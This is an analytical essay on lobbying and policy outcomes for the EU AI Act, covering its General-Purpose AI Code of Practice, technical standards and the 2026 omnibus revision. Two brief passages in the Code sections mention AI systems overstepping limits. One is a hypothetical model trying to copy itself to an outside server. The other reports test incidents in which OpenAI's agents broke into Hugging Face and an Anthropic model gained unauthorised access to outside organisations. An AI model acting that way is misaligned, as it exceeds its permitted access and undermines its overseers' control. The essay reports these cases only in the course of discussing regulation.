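The final Act contains bans that the proposal lacked. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet, and employers and schools may not use AI to read people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. But Parliament had also wanted to ban emotion recognition by police and border guards, and all live facial recognition in public places.

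*The AI Act Roller Coaster* (Palmiotto, 2025) traces how protection of fundamental rights rose and fell as the text moved between institutions with very different views. A coalition of rights groups concluded that the Act failed to set a gold standard for human rights (Amnesty International, 2024).

The main opponents of these groups were often governments rather than companies. France wanted to use AI against crime and terrorism and, according to the Green European Journal, pressed Parliament to soften the limits on biometric surveillance. Governments in the Council also added the exemptions for police and national security. Companies that sell surveillance systems benefited, but interior ministries had their own reasons to want the exemptions. Counting every defeat for civil society as a victory for business would therefore misrepresent this part of the Act.

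### Two accounts of who won

In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and large technology companies had "successfully captured the policy-making process". It pointed out that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests, and that negotiators had deleted most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed for general-purpose AI. It also quoted Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, calling the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha saying that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line".

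The companies say they were giving useful advice. OpenAI told Time that policymakers had asked it to comment on the draft, and that it supported the EU's goal of making AI safe. Mistral and Aleph Alpha argued that strict rules would stop Europe from building an industry that could keep up with America and China. Even after the deal, Mensch argued that the Act should not force Mistral to reveal business secrets.

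The two accounts largely agree that companies had privileged access, asked for lighter duties than Parliament wanted, and got them. They disagree about whether Parliament's duties were necessary, which the outcome of the lobbying cannot show. Corporate Europe Observatory thinks they were and so sees the result as capture, while the companies think lawmakers corrected a mistake.

### How the baseline changes the winner

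Dür and colleagues measure an actor's success as its distance from the baseline minus its distance from the outcome, so the result also depends heavily on the baseline.

Suppose that 0 means no special duties for developers of general-purpose models and 100 means treating all their models as high-risk. Put developers' ideal at 10, civil society's at 100 and the final Act at 45. These positions are invented, as are those of the two alternative baselines in the table:

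| Baseline | Developers' score | Civil society's score |
|---|---|---|
| No law (0) | 10 − 35 = −25 | 100 − 55 = +45 |
| The three governments' paper (15) | 5 − 35 = −30 | 85 − 55 = +30 |
| Parliament's text (70) | 60 − 35 = +25 | 30 − 55 = −25 |

The winner changes from row to row, even though the law is the same, because the baseline changes. The exact position of the final Act matters less, since any outcome between 20 and 70 would produce the same winners and losers. Much of the disagreement over whether business won is therefore about which baseline to use.

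The developers' ideal point matters more. If Mistral's true ideal point was 30, as the phrase "perfectly manageable" might suggest, it gained 15 points even compared with no law.

Dür and colleagues use the first baseline, which shows whether the Act left the public better protected. But after ChatGPT the EU was unlikely to leave these models without any rules. Measuring from Parliament's text instead exaggerates what developers gained, because MEPs knew they would have to bargain with the Council and so had reason to ask for more than they expected to get.

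Influence depends on the law the EU would have passed if no developer had lobbied, so neither baseline measures it. Because nobody can observe that law, researchers have to look for evidence of what changed lawmakers' minds.

### What caused the retreat

In his undergraduate thesis at Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, Wang (2025) argues that lawmakers resisted the large American companies until June 2023 and gave way only after the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha joined the lobbying. In his account, the start-ups had direct access to their own governments, seemed more credible and shared the EU's wish for technological independence. The timing fits his argument, but he overstates lawmakers' earlier resistance, since Parliament had already met some of OpenAI's main requests.

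France's change of position is the best evidence that the start-ups mattered. In 2022, France itself proposed rules for general-purpose systems. Mistral was founded the following year, and by November 2023 France was leading the opposition to rules for foundation models. However, a government that hopes for a national champion may protect it without being asked, so Mistral's existence could have changed France's position even without Cédric O's lobbying.

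Germany also had aims of its own. In April 2023, before Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings, an internal memo recommended that the economy ministry make itself "visible" on AI because the subject was getting so much coverage. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, said that Germany had to regulate applications rather than technology to play in "the top AI league". This was Aleph Alpha's argument, but Wissing may have adopted it because it suited a policy he already favoured. Italy joined France and Germany although it had no developer as prominent as theirs.

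Large American developers benefited from the retreat too. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, reported that they lobbied less towards the end of the talks because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million, and Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying. The timing is suspicious but does not show that the two companies coordinated, since Mistral had its own reasons to want light rules. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026) points out that researchers know little about how often groups get what they want without actively lobbying, and Microsoft and Google may have done so here.

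*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis from Leiden University, offers an explanation that does not depend on lobbying. Lake used a program that sorted sentences by theme to compare 326 position papers from the 2020 consultation with the final Act. Demands expressed as procedures and responsibilities matched the Act better than broad appeals to values or innovation did. Lake concludes that the legal process filters out ideas that officials cannot turn into enforceable rules.

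This may explain why many ethical demands disappeared, but not the retreat on general-purpose AI, where negotiators removed duties that Parliament had already written as legal text. Lake's method also measures which themes a document emphasises, not how strict its rules are, so demands for oversight by the company and by an independent body could count as the same theme.

The case is strong evidence that developers had privileged access and fair evidence that start-ups influenced the French and German positions. It can't show how far the final text would have differed without them. Ministry drafts from before and after the meetings would help answer that, particularly if they showed officials abandoning a position they had defended.

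The case also poses problems for all three views of lobbying. If business simply dominated, developers backed by the EU's three largest countries should have been able to keep binding safety duties out of the Act. The duties do not fit neatly with the idea that the Commission drives new regulation either, because it originally saw no need for them. Public attention helps explain why Parliament acted in June 2023, but general-purpose AI was still in the news when the three governments turned against the rules that November.

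## The Code of Practice and technical standards written after the vote

All three views of lobbying predict that companies do well once an argument moves from a law to its technical details. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, only partly fits this prediction. Developers won several points, mostly at the expense of groups that defend fundamental rights. But the Code requires developers to have outsiders evaluate the most capable models, which the AI Act does not clearly require.

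### Why the Act leaves so much to later documents

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that lawmakers added general-purpose models late in the negotiations, which left the rules on them underspecified. The Act does not set out which tests developers must run for "systemic" risks, meaning severe risks that could spread widely, or how much risk is too much. Models also change faster than the EU can amend a law. And a vague duty lets lawmakers who disagree vote for the same text and keep arguing afterwards.

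Three kinds of document fill in the details:

| Document | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | For general-purpose models, independent experts appointed by the Commission | Voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply, and other developers must show this in another way |
| Harmonised standard | Committees of private standards bodies | Voluntary. Authorities presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers |
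| Guidelines | The Commission | Explain how the Commission reads the law, but courts can disagree |

The Act gives developers a stronger role than other groups when the EU draws up a code. Article 56, reproduced in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, says the AI Office may invite developers to take part in drawing it up, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".

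### How the experts drafted the Code

The AI Office began work on the Code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people. It chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs with no financial interest in the outcome, including Yoshua Bengio, to write the text. They led four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance.

The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they received 427 replies to an opening consultation, 354 to a survey on the first draft and 336 to one on the second. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025, but the final version came out on 10 July.

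In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were indeed outnumbered. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based on lobbying papers and insider interviews, counts roughly 30 developers and about 350 other organisations.

The developers, however, had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission justified these by calling developers the Code's "main addressees". Everyone else took part in large online meetings, where they could speak only if they had a slot and could not write comments. They submitted questions in advance, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the ten most popular. Insiders told the two campaign groups that nobody circulated the promised minutes of the developers' workshops.

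Civil society groups complained that their participation was token. They got their own workshop only after the third draft, and Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said officials told them at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. Many groups had one or two people to follow the whole process, and they received drafts at short notice. Reporters Without Borders walked out. Others stayed because they feared the Code would be weaker without them, although they knew their presence made the process look more legitimate.

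Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

The gap in access seems to have widened towards the end. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that the Commission had met separately with a few leading American companies and shown the latest text only to them. Neither writer is neutral. Paul Nemitz is a retired Commission director who worked on fundamental rights, and Amin Oueslati works for The Future Society, which lobbies on AI safety.

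Corporate Europe Observatory also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant, and another, the think tank CEPS, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. The consultants organised meetings and, according to insiders, summarised written comments. Biased summaries could have affected the code, but nobody has presented an example of one.

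### What the companies asked for and what they got

The clearest list of industry demands is *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register. It probably came from Microsoft. The register file that lists it has the same time stamp, to the second, as a change to the record of Microsoft's German subsidiary (German Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025).

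These demands, and one that Google and Microsoft had made on the second draft, can be compared with the final text, which is available in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

| Subject | What companies wanted | Final Code | Who came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation of models | Make it optional | Required, with two exceptions | AI safety groups |
| Harmful manipulation | Take it off the list of risks that every signatory must assess | On the list | Civil society |
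| Large-scale illegal discrimination | Take it off the same list | Off the list, though companies must consider discrimination | Developers |
| Near misses | No duty to report them | Reported only in connection with a serious incident | Mostly developers |

**Outside evaluation.** The lobbying paper argued that the Act lets companies choose between internal and external testing, that few outsiders are able to assess such risks, and that the science is immature. The Disruptive Competition Project, a blog run by the technology association CCIA, added that negotiators on the Act had explicitly rejected mandatory external assessment. The third draft had already given developers some of what they wanted by narrowing outside evaluation compared with the second, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025).

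The final Code still requires evaluators who do not depend on the developer financially or in any other way. They must have enough time, information and access to the model, and the developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

The first exception covers a model that is no more capable or dangerous than one already known to be acceptably safe. A developer's most advanced model will rarely qualify. The second applies when a company cannot find a qualified outside evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is a loophole, because the company judges both the candidates and the risk, but it is much narrower than making outside evaluation optional would be.

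The second draft of the Code required developers to assess the risk of "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for this assessment to become optional, and the third draft moved the risk to a list for "potential consideration". Seven MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested that assessing many risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported.

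In the final Code, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. To identify further risks, signatories must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination and threats to privacy and democratic processes. This gave rights groups back a little of what they had lost in the third draft. But a developer can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, in which case it does not have to test for discrimination.

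Developers had a reasonable legal argument that discrimination is not a systemic risk under the Act, because such a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models and small models can also discriminate. The digital-rights group CDT disagreed in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), pointing out that the Act's definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights and that its preamble names discrimination and privacy as examples.

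**Incident reporting.** A developer must send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Near misses are events that could have become serious incidents but did not. The final Code mentions them only as part of the pattern behind an incident that did happen. A developer that caught a model trying to copy itself to an outside server might not have to tell anyone. This matters for AI safety because regulators need to learn from near misses rather than wait for a series of disasters.

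Industry also welcomed less prescriptive rules. The third draft dropped performance indicators, and the German digital association Bitkom was pleased that the safety rules now specified results rather than methods. That gives developers room to improve their tests but makes it harder for an outsider to show that a developer has broken the Code.

### Why AI safety did better than fundamental rights

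Protection against discrimination fared worse than testing for weapons risks, even though rights groups are better organised than AI safety groups. This is the opposite of what we would expect if lobbying by citizen groups had decided the outcome.

One explanation, which accounts for the list of risks fairly well, is that developers had less to lose from rules on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies on testing for such capabilities before the drafting began, so the Code partly formalized what they were already doing. Testing every use of a model for discrimination would have been newer and more open-ended.

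It does not explain why the Code requires outside evaluation, which industry bodies opposed. The best explanation is who drafted the Code. Bengio had publicly called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and he and his colleagues could keep a duty in the text without winning a vote. Culpepper expects expert committees to favour business because companies appoint many of the experts, but here the Commission appointed them and excluded people with a financial interest. The chairs also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the safety rules, so they could ask for more than would be reasonable for an entire industry.

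Journalists in Brussels followed the Code closely, and in April 2025 the American government wrote to the Commission to criticise it. But few voters had probably heard of the clause on outside evaluation. If only public attention could defeat developers on a technical point, they should have won on this clause.

An insider at a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that tech companies resisted the copyright rules more than anything else in the Code, and that the pushback on outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" the pushback on copyright. The third draft replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information. The final version then set significantly stricter requirements, according to the law firm Freshfields. Both sides had concentrated interests, so it would be surprising if either had prevailed in every draft.

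### Signing as leverage

Developers could press for a weaker Code by threatening not to sign it. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that this gave large companies leverage because some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by how many of them joined. A civil society representative similarly told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission would give companies "enough to get them to sign". The final text may therefore be weaker than the chairs would have written on their own, even where it is stricter than developers wanted.

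The threat not to sign had limits, because a company that refuses must still obey the Act and prove that its own methods are good enough. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out in June 2025 that the Commission could adopt the Code, or a stricter version, without the companies' signatures.

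Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic signed too. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories.

Meta refused to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". It had announced in February 2025, five months before the final text, that it would not sign, which suggests that no likely concession would have changed its mind.

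Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Microsoft may have written the paper against compulsory outside evaluation, yet it signed a Code that includes this duty. The duty may have been more workable than the paper suggested. Nemitz and Oueslati compare such complaints to those of Google, which once called requests to delete personal data unmanageable and now handles hundreds of thousands a year. Microsoft may also have disliked the duty but preferred signing the Code to proving compliance on its own.

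### How the Commission applies the Code

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market when the duties began, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the requests covered how developers protect their models from theft, how they monitor use and how much access they give outside evaluators. The Commission's first checks thus included the clause that industry had tried to make optional. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de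 sécurité* reports that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. The Commission can go on to evaluate models itself, order changes and fine companies up to 3% of annual turnover.

The first difficult cases involve OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in summer 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and testing. Signatories have promised to manage risks throughout development, including before a model goes on sale. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable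 to enforce part of that promise.

Interpreting the Code has become another technical process. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) deals only with one of the Code's ten safety commitments, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for severe risks. Signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently.

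The nearest equivalent for everyone else is the Act's advisory forum. Civil society groups had complained about its long delay. It held its second meeting in November 2026 and elected two chairs, one from CDT's European office and one from a Portuguese AI company (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French safety group CeSIA have also asked EU leaders for full enforcement. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims independently, since the most demanding duties still depend on what companies declare about themselves.

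### Who writes the standards

For high-risk systems such as recruitment software, harmonised standards are supposed to supply the details. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical engineering), to write them. They do this in a joint committee, JTC 21.

Each country's standards institute forms its own committee on AI and sends experts to JTC 21. Working groups of these experts write a draft, the institutes collect comments on it in their own countries, and the national delegations vote on it. The Commission then decides whether to accept the standard. JTC 21 fell far behind schedule, which later became an argument for postponing the duties.

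Only 9% of JTC 21's members come from civil society organisations, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). The other 91% include academics and officials sent by institutes, as well as business representatives. Civil society's share is still lower than the 16% of Commission meetings in which NGOs take part, and JTC 21 has no independent chairs to make up for it.

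Staff time is probably the largest expense of taking part. If an expert costs her employer €100,000 a year and spends a fifth of her time on the committee for three years, the total is €60,000 before travel and any fee that her national institute charges. That would be negligible for a large developer but a sizeable part of a small NGO's budget. One expert also cannot attend several working groups at once.

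The EU pays for some representation of consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in standard-setting, but none of these groups exists to work on AI safety.

Large technology companies also want Europe to adopt international standards from ISO and IEC, the global equivalents of CEN and CENELEC. They have a fair reason, since one set of rules worldwide would cut their costs. But Corporate Europe Observatory argues that these standards often conflict with the AI Act. ISO and IEC's guidance on managing AI risks, for instance, defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, so a company could manage that risk very well and still neglect the health, safety and rights of the people the Act is meant to protect.

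Standards could eventually matter for AI safety too. The Code's third draft describes the Code as a possible "bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard". If a standard replaced the Code, a committee much like JTC 21 would decide what counts as an adequate outside evaluation. AI safety groups would then have to defend the clause on such evaluations again, without the support of independent chairs.

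### Whether technical rules need the companies' expertise

Developers can answer that people who have never trained a large model should not write the rules for it alone. This is largely true, because developers know how long an evaluation takes, which tests give misleading results and what access could expose a model to theft. A rule that ignored these facts might be impossible to follow or, worse, easy to follow but useless. The Commission cannot yet replace that knowledge. Its evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, while the Code's chairs had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

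But the argument is a better reason to consult developers than to let them decide. Thirteen people from outside the companies wrote the Code, and most leading developers signed it, so outsiders evidently got the knowledge they needed. Many of the disputed points were also not technical. Engineers can estimate how often a model discriminates, but they have no special authority on whether Europe should count that as a systemic risk.

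The shortage of qualified external evaluators is partly a result of the rules. Few people will build a business evaluating models if developers can decline to hire them, so making evaluation optional because evaluators are scarce would help prolong the shortage. The final Code's exception for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one is a better response, provided that the AI Office checks how hard they looked.

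The need for expertise does not justify excluding other groups from the discussions. If the chairs had published what developers told them in the separate workshops, with trade secrets removed, academics and civil society groups could have challenged claims about cost and feasibility before the next draft.

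## The 2025–2026 revision of the AI Act

The AI omnibus reversed the positions of business and civil society. The Commission proposed loosening the 2024 Act, companies wanted the change, and citizen groups defended the existing law. The revision is therefore the best test of why citizen groups had often done better than business on the laws that Dür and colleagues studied. If the groups had mainly benefited from the Commission's support, they should have lost this time, but if they had influence of their own, they should have saved some of the protections that the Commission wanted to cut.

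### From the Draghi report to the proposal

In September 2024, a month after the AI Act entered into force, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and central banker, published a report arguing that the EU had to streamline its laws to keep up economically. Companies that disliked the Act could now cite Draghi instead of their own interests.

*“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups, held in September and October 2025. Most companies supported the Act's aims but complained about overlapping laws, vague definitions and paperwork. Civil society groups warned against reopening the Act and wanted its loopholes closed instead. Both sides wanted guidance and technical standards sooner. The findings suggest that few companies wanted to abolish the Act, but the sample was small and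 the German AI Association supported the study.

The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, together with a separate one on data protection and privacy. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026) complained that the Commission had skipped public consultation and impact assessments. The claim about consultation is a little too strong, since the Commission had collected written comments on its plans to simplify digital law. People could also comment until 29 January 2026, but only on a text the Commission had already chosen.

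Consultation can become one-sided when the Commission wants to loosen rules quickly, as happened with Omnibus I, an earlier package that cut companies' sustainability duties. *By invitation only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), a study for Transparency International EU, reports that the Commission held no public consultation but convened a closed roundtable on 6 February 2025, 20 days before it presented the proposal. At least two-thirds of the 110 organisations on the roundtable's list represented business, and 13 were NGOs. Twelve organisations were not on the transparency register. Transparency International EU obtained the list only 17 months later, after a formal request and an appeal.

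That study concerns a different law and shows who had access, so it doesn't establish who influenced the AI omnibus. But the Commission could reuse the method it describes. According to Kergueno and colleagues, the Commission's April 2026 working methods let a single commissioner decide when to skip consultation.

### Parliament and the Council switch roles

Parliament wanted a stricter AI Act than most governments did in 2023, but in 2026 it was more willing than the Council to exempt industry. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments*, reported in February that centrist and conservative MEPs wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI from the Act, while progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement and opposed most of the Commission's cuts.

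Parliament nevertheless adopted its negotiating position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations* (2026). A majority that large must have included many progressives. The text also contained a ban on AI that makes fake nude pictures of real people, which made it harder to oppose.

The main dispute was over AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machines, toys and medical devices. At the Hannover industrial fair in April, the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to free industrial AI from the Act's restrictions. Yet on 23 April Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that governments had rejected any weakening of these rules. Germany could not win over the Council alone, but a majority of MEPs supported it on this question.

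Talks on 28 April failed after 12 hours. iubenda, which sells compliance software, reported in *AI Omnibus trilogue collapses* that negotiators had by then agreed on most of the package, including a delay to December 2027 for many high-risk systems. Without a deal, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August 2026. Neither institution wanted that, so each could withhold consent to the delay to win concessions on industrial AI.

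In a compromise reached on 7 May, governments agreed to exempt machinery and Parliament gave up similar exemptions for other products. On 16 June MEPs approved the deal by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament announced in *AI Act* (2026). Support had fallen by 146 votes since March, though most MEPs unhappy with the deal abstained rather than voting against it. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

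### Who got what

The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is looser than the 2024 Act on most of the disputed points. Compared with what the Commission had proposed, the picture is more mixed:

| Subject | Compared with the 2024 Act | Compared with the Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Later | Fixed at the latest dates proposed |
| AI in machinery | Looser | Looser |
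| Registration of systems that companies judge to be exempt | Slightly looser | Stricter |
| Use of sensitive data to check for bias | Looser | Stricter |
| AI that makes fake nude pictures | New ban | New ban |
| Duties on the most capable models | Unchanged | Unchanged |

#### The delay

Business got the extra time it wanted. Duties for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a delay of one year. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that business unanimously welcomed the extension, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection.

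The law firm Morgan Lewis, in a note to clients titled *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), advises companies to treat the change mainly as extra time. Raposo (2026) goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act regulates too much and that the changes are more cosmetic than real.

But the delay also has a lasting effect, because the high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its maker significantly changes the design. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 can therefore sell the same version for years without meeting them. Under the old dates, it would have had to comply from launch. Makers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many AI products change so often that they will lose the exemption, but it also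 gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged.

#### Machinery

The exemption for machinery went beyond what the Commission had proposed. BHRRC's *EU Council Parliament agree to water down AI Act*, which reproduces a Reuters report, says the exemption followed calls from the German engineering company Siemens and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. VDMA, the German machine builders' association, had asked for exactly this change in a position paper. It wanted the EU to move machinery from one part of an annex to another, so that machine builders would be subject to the EU's machinery law and only a few articles of the AI Act.

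As a condition of the exemption, the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028, including rules on risk management, record-keeping and incident reports. These must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from an industry association whose members include the largest American technology companies, claimed that the change would save a typical small manufacturer up to €600,000 in its first year. The saving will be smaller if the Commission copies most of the AI Act's requirements into the machinery law.

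Manufacturers of medical devices did not get an exemption, which DIGITALEUROPE called a missed opportunity. Instead, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where other product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and may then lift the overlapping duties. Companies can therefore make their case again in a technical procedure, where they should do well according to all three views of lobbying.

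Germany's support makes it hard to say how much the companies' lobbying achieved. *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says that Germany pushed hard to limit the Act's reach over industry. As Lindblom's theory would predict, Merz had reason to worry about German manufacturing whether or not Siemens lobbied him.

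#### The ban on "nudification"

The new ban covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It has applied since 2 December 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the ban was not in the Commission's proposal, and Parliament and the Council added it in March. They were reacting to public anger over pictures people made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

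Nobody may sell a system designed for this purpose or use any system to make such material. The developer of a general image generator breaks the law only if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such pictures out of it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Lawyers will argue over those words, but the rule requires developers to prevent misuse, not merely react to it.

#### Clauses that lawmakers restored

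The Commission proposed that companies no longer have to register a system in a public database if they judge it exempt from the high-risk rules. Outsiders would then have had little chance of learning which companies were using the exemption. Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*, another law firm's summary, reports that lawmakers restored the duty to register and only shortened the form.

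The 2024 Act let developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to check for bias. The omnibus extends this permission to other developers and to organisations that use AI, but lawmakers reinstated a test of strict necessity that the Commission had wanted to relax. Rights groups may have mixed feelings about this clause, since it is hard to discover that software discriminates against an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

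These clauses are the best sign that citizen groups had some influence of their own, because lawmakers kept protections that the Commission had tried to cut. EDRi had lobbied MEPs against such cuts. But the EU's data protection authorities also sent lawmakers a joint opinion in January 2026, and governments may have had their own reasons for keeping the protections. It is therefore unclear how much credit the groups deserve.

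#### The most capable models

The omnibus did not change the AI safety duties on developers of the most capable models. The main related change is procedural. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a binding act, and now only publishes its view on whether the code is adequate.

The AI Office even gained powers. It alone now supervises most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as a model developer's own chatbot. It can inspect premises, demand access to these systems and impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. The law also provides for the office to have "adequate resources" but sets no amount.

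AI safety groups probably deserve little of the credit for the safety duties surviving the omnibus, because the Commission had not proposed to cut those duties. The Commission itself supervises the models the duties cover, and Dür and colleagues argue that its departments want more to do, so it had little reason to shrink its role. Developers may also have had less to gain from removing the duties than in 2023, because the duties already applied and most leading developers had signed the Code of Practice. The omnibus therefore shows that the safety duties can survive a deregulation drive, but not whether their supporters could defend them against a Commission that wanted to cut them.

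### Scoring a law that removes rules

If the omnibus had failed, the 2024 Act would have remained as it was, so the Act is the reversion point in Dür and colleagues' formula. Citizen groups that wanted to keep the Act unchanged therefore could not score above zero.

The registration clause shows how much this matters. Suppose that 0 means no registration and 100 means the full duty in the 2024 Act, and put the shortened form at 90. The last number is a guess, but any high number gives the same pattern:

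| Baseline | Citizen group that wants 100 | Company that wants 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Act (100) | 0 − 10 = −10 | 100 − 90 = +10 |
| Commission's proposal (0) | 100 − 10 = +90 | 0 − 90 = −90 |

If success is measured from the 2024 Act, the company won and the citizen group lost, although lawmakers kept nearly the whole duty. The citizen group won easily if success is measured from the proposal, as in Klüver's method. The formula gives citizen groups low scores here for the same reason it gave companies low scores in the original study. Citizen groups could gain only on the new ban, because the reversion point there was no ban.

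The effect of the delay is also hard to measure because the 2024 Act might not have worked properly in August 2026. Suppose 100 now means high-risk duties in full operation, and missing standards and authorities would have kept the real figure at 60 until December 2027. A citizen group that wanted 100 then lost 60 points during those months by getting no duties at all. If the Act would have worked perfectly, the loss is 100. Civil society groups tend to compare the omnibus with the law as written, while companies tend to compare it with the confusion they expected without a delay.

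The formula also assumes that an actor always prefers an outcome closer to what it wanted. But on machinery, VDMA said that lawmakers should keep the original text if they could not agree on a substantial simplification, because a halfway solution might only create more confusion. This may have been a bargaining tactic, but the argument is plausible, since a machine builder that has prepared for one set of rules can be worse off under a compromise that sends it back and forth between two.

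### Whether public attention explains the result

The omnibus appears to fit the prediction that technical-looking cuts pass while cuts to well-known protections fail. *Recent Amendments To The EU AI Act* (FFF Legal, 2026), an article by a Maltese law firm, describes the EU as postponing economically burdensome duties while strengthening rules on sensitive subjects such as deepfakes. Some coverage followed the same pattern. *EU reaches tentative deal on simpler AI rules* (Vaid, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, opened with the ban and then covered the changes to the AI Act.

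However, the ban is weak evidence that public attention can defeat business lobbying, because few companies had a reason to fight it. Most large developers already try to stop their models from producing such pictures, and no respectable trade association wants to be seen defending them. A better test of the theory would be a widely reported dispute over a clause that companies badly wanted to win. The Grok scandal probably explains why lawmakers acted when they did, since the Commission had proposed nothing on the subject four months earlier.

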